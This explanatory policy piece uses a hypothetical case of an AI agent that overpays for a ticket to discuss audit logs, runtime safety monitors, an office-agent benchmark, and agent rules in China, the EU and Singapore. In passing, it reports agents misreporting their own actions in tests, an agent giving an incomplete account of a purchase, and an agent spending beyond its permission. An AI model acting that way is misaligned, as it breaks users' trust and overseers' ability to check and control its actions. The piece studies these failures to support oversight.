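Lin Yue notices the charge the next morning. Magpie's maker must handle her complaint under the 2023 measures, but it sets its own time limits, so an answer due within 15 days could arrive long after Friday's train. The payment pact calls for a way to reverse errors, but it is only self-regulation. She can also demand a copy of her personal data, which would include her request but perhaps little else. Whether she recovers the 180 yuan would depend largely on who was at fault, and both sides need a record to establish that.

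A useful log entry for the payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 08:14:22 | The order of events |
| Task number | LY-20417, also sent to RailHare and the payment company | Which entries in the three companies' logs belong together |
| User's words | "Get me a train ticket to Shanghai for Friday, under 600 yuan" | What she asked for |
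| Permission | One ticket, at most 600 yuan in total, expires at midnight | What Magpie was allowed to do |
| Agent | Magpie's identity code, software version and model | Which system acted, and whether a recent update had changed it |
| Source relied on | Copy of RailHare's page | Why Magpie treated 560 yuan as the price |
| Action | Pay RailHare 780 yuan: fare 560, seat guarantee 220 | What Magpie tried to do |
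| Prompt | "Pay for your ticket to Shanghai?" | What she knew when she agreed |
| Response | Yes, after 0.9 seconds | Whether she had time to read it |
| Result | Payment accepted; 220 yuan not refundable | What she can still undo |
| Written by | The phone's operating system | Whether the agent could have altered the entry |

No binding rule requires an entry like this. The Alliance's guide covers the user's words, the action and the authorisation. Identity codes are now part of device licensing. The company would decide whether to include the page, the shared task number and the exact prompt.

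The last field is included because agents have misreported their own actions in tests, so something other than the agent should keep the record. The phone's operating system can do this for a preinstalled assistant, and the payment company can record the amount separately.

The response time would also be useful outside this dispute. If Magpie's maker found that most users approve payments in under a second, it would know more reliably than from any survey that its prompt wasn't working. Regulators could ask for the same figure.

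The entry contains personal information, so it needs limits too. It doesn't have to include Lin Yue's identity number, which she needs to buy a train ticket but not to complain about its price. Deletion also needs limits, because nothing obliges a company to stop deleting its logs when a customer complains.

### Catching the mistake from the record

A log can also prevent losses if something checks it before the payment goes through. Here the permission field contains 600 and the action field contains 780. A few lines of ordinary software could compare the two numbers and refuse the payment, using no information about trains or resellers.

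Most mistakes aren't so easy to express as numbers, and researchers are training models to find them in an agent's history of actions. AgentDoG, a diagnostic system from Shanghai AI Lab, reads the whole sequence rather than one message at a time. That suits Lin Yue's purchase, in which each step looks reasonable on its own. AgentDoG comes in versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a company could probably afford to run one alongside every purchase. Its test set covers about 1,575 tools.

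AgentDoG ranks above larger general models, but a payment company would also need to know how often it misses bad purchases and how often it interrupts good ones. Such systems look for unsafe behaviour, so they may miss an overpriced ticket, which is closer to a poor buying decision.

Tianjin University's AIR also responds to the failures it detects. According to AI Safety in China, it monitors an agent as it runs, guides it through containing the damage and recovering, and then writes a new rule to block similar failures. In tests on coding agents, robots and agents that operate a computer, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage. For Lin Yue, recovery would mean cancelling the order, if RailHare's terms still allowed it, and buying the 575-yuan seat. The agent would also need permission to cancel and rebook on its own.

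Any such check should look at the order itself, not Magpie's account of it. A message such as "I found you a seat for 560 yuan" is true but incomplete. The office test by Bisconti and colleagues also judges what the agent did rather than what it reported. Each of its 157 scenarios starts with harmless requests and later introduces a risky one. Across nine models, the agents left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 20.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 92.9%. With differences that large, the model inside Magpie may matter more than any setting Lin Yue chooses, and she couldn't learn how safely it acts from China's filing test, which grades answers.

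### The same purchase in the EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs for at least six months, the same period as in China. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

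An assistant that buys train tickets isn't on the high-risk list, so these articles wouldn't help a passenger in Paris on any of those dates. Article 50 covers more systems and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but Lin Yue already knew that. *AI Identity*, the paper on identifying agents, adds that the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority it was given. Even where Article 14 applies, the oversight it requires may be hard for people to carry out. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining how people do it.

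Singapore's regulator IMDA published a voluntary framework specifically for agents in January 2026. It has four parts: limit the risks in advance, keep people accountable, add technical controls, and help users meet their own responsibilities. Companies are to decide when an agent needs a person's approval, especially before actions that are hard to reverse, and to check that this oversight keeps working. Including this check fits the evidence on approvals better than only telling agents to ask for approval, because a company that checked would find the approvals that people tap in less than a second.

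The University of Hong Kong's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls China's approach, with its list of 19 priority uses, top-down and Singapore's bottom-up. That is a fair description of who sets the agenda, but it matters less to a buyer, since neither the Opinions nor the Singaporean framework requires an assistant's maker to put the price in the prompt. China could change that faster, because the ministry that licenses phones could add the requirement to its tests.

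### How an international index measures agent rules

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from advanced AI. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work, and companies including Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed. The report grades each country from S (best) to D on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. One indicator covers permissions, division of responsibility and traceability for agents.

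| Tier | What a country needs on agents |
|---|---|
| S | An official document on agents, limits on permissions, human oversight of risky operations, published logs or technical descriptions from its companies, and regulatory action on specific products |
| A | An official document on agents, either limits on permissions or human oversight, and regulatory action on specific products |
| B | An official document on agents |
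| C | Some basis for oversight, divided responsibilities or traceability |
| D | Less than that |

About a third of the countries reached S or A, well below the two-thirds that did so for setting and updating AI standards but above the fifth for controls on deployment and permissions in general.

By these criteria, China belongs in tier A at least, though the index itself did not assign this grade. The Opinions are an official document on agents, item 6 limits what an agent may do without authorisation, and the OpenClaw alerts of March 2026 count as action on a specific product. Whether China reaches tier S would depend partly on how much Chinese companies have published about their agents' logs.

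The criteria give credit for official documents even if they aren't binding, and a risk advisory counts as regulatory action. A country can therefore reach tier A without any enforceable rules on agents. MIIT's November notice, which is enforceable through licensing, came too late for the assessment. Under the published criteria, it would raise a country already in tier A only if that country's companies had also published how their agents' actions can be traced.
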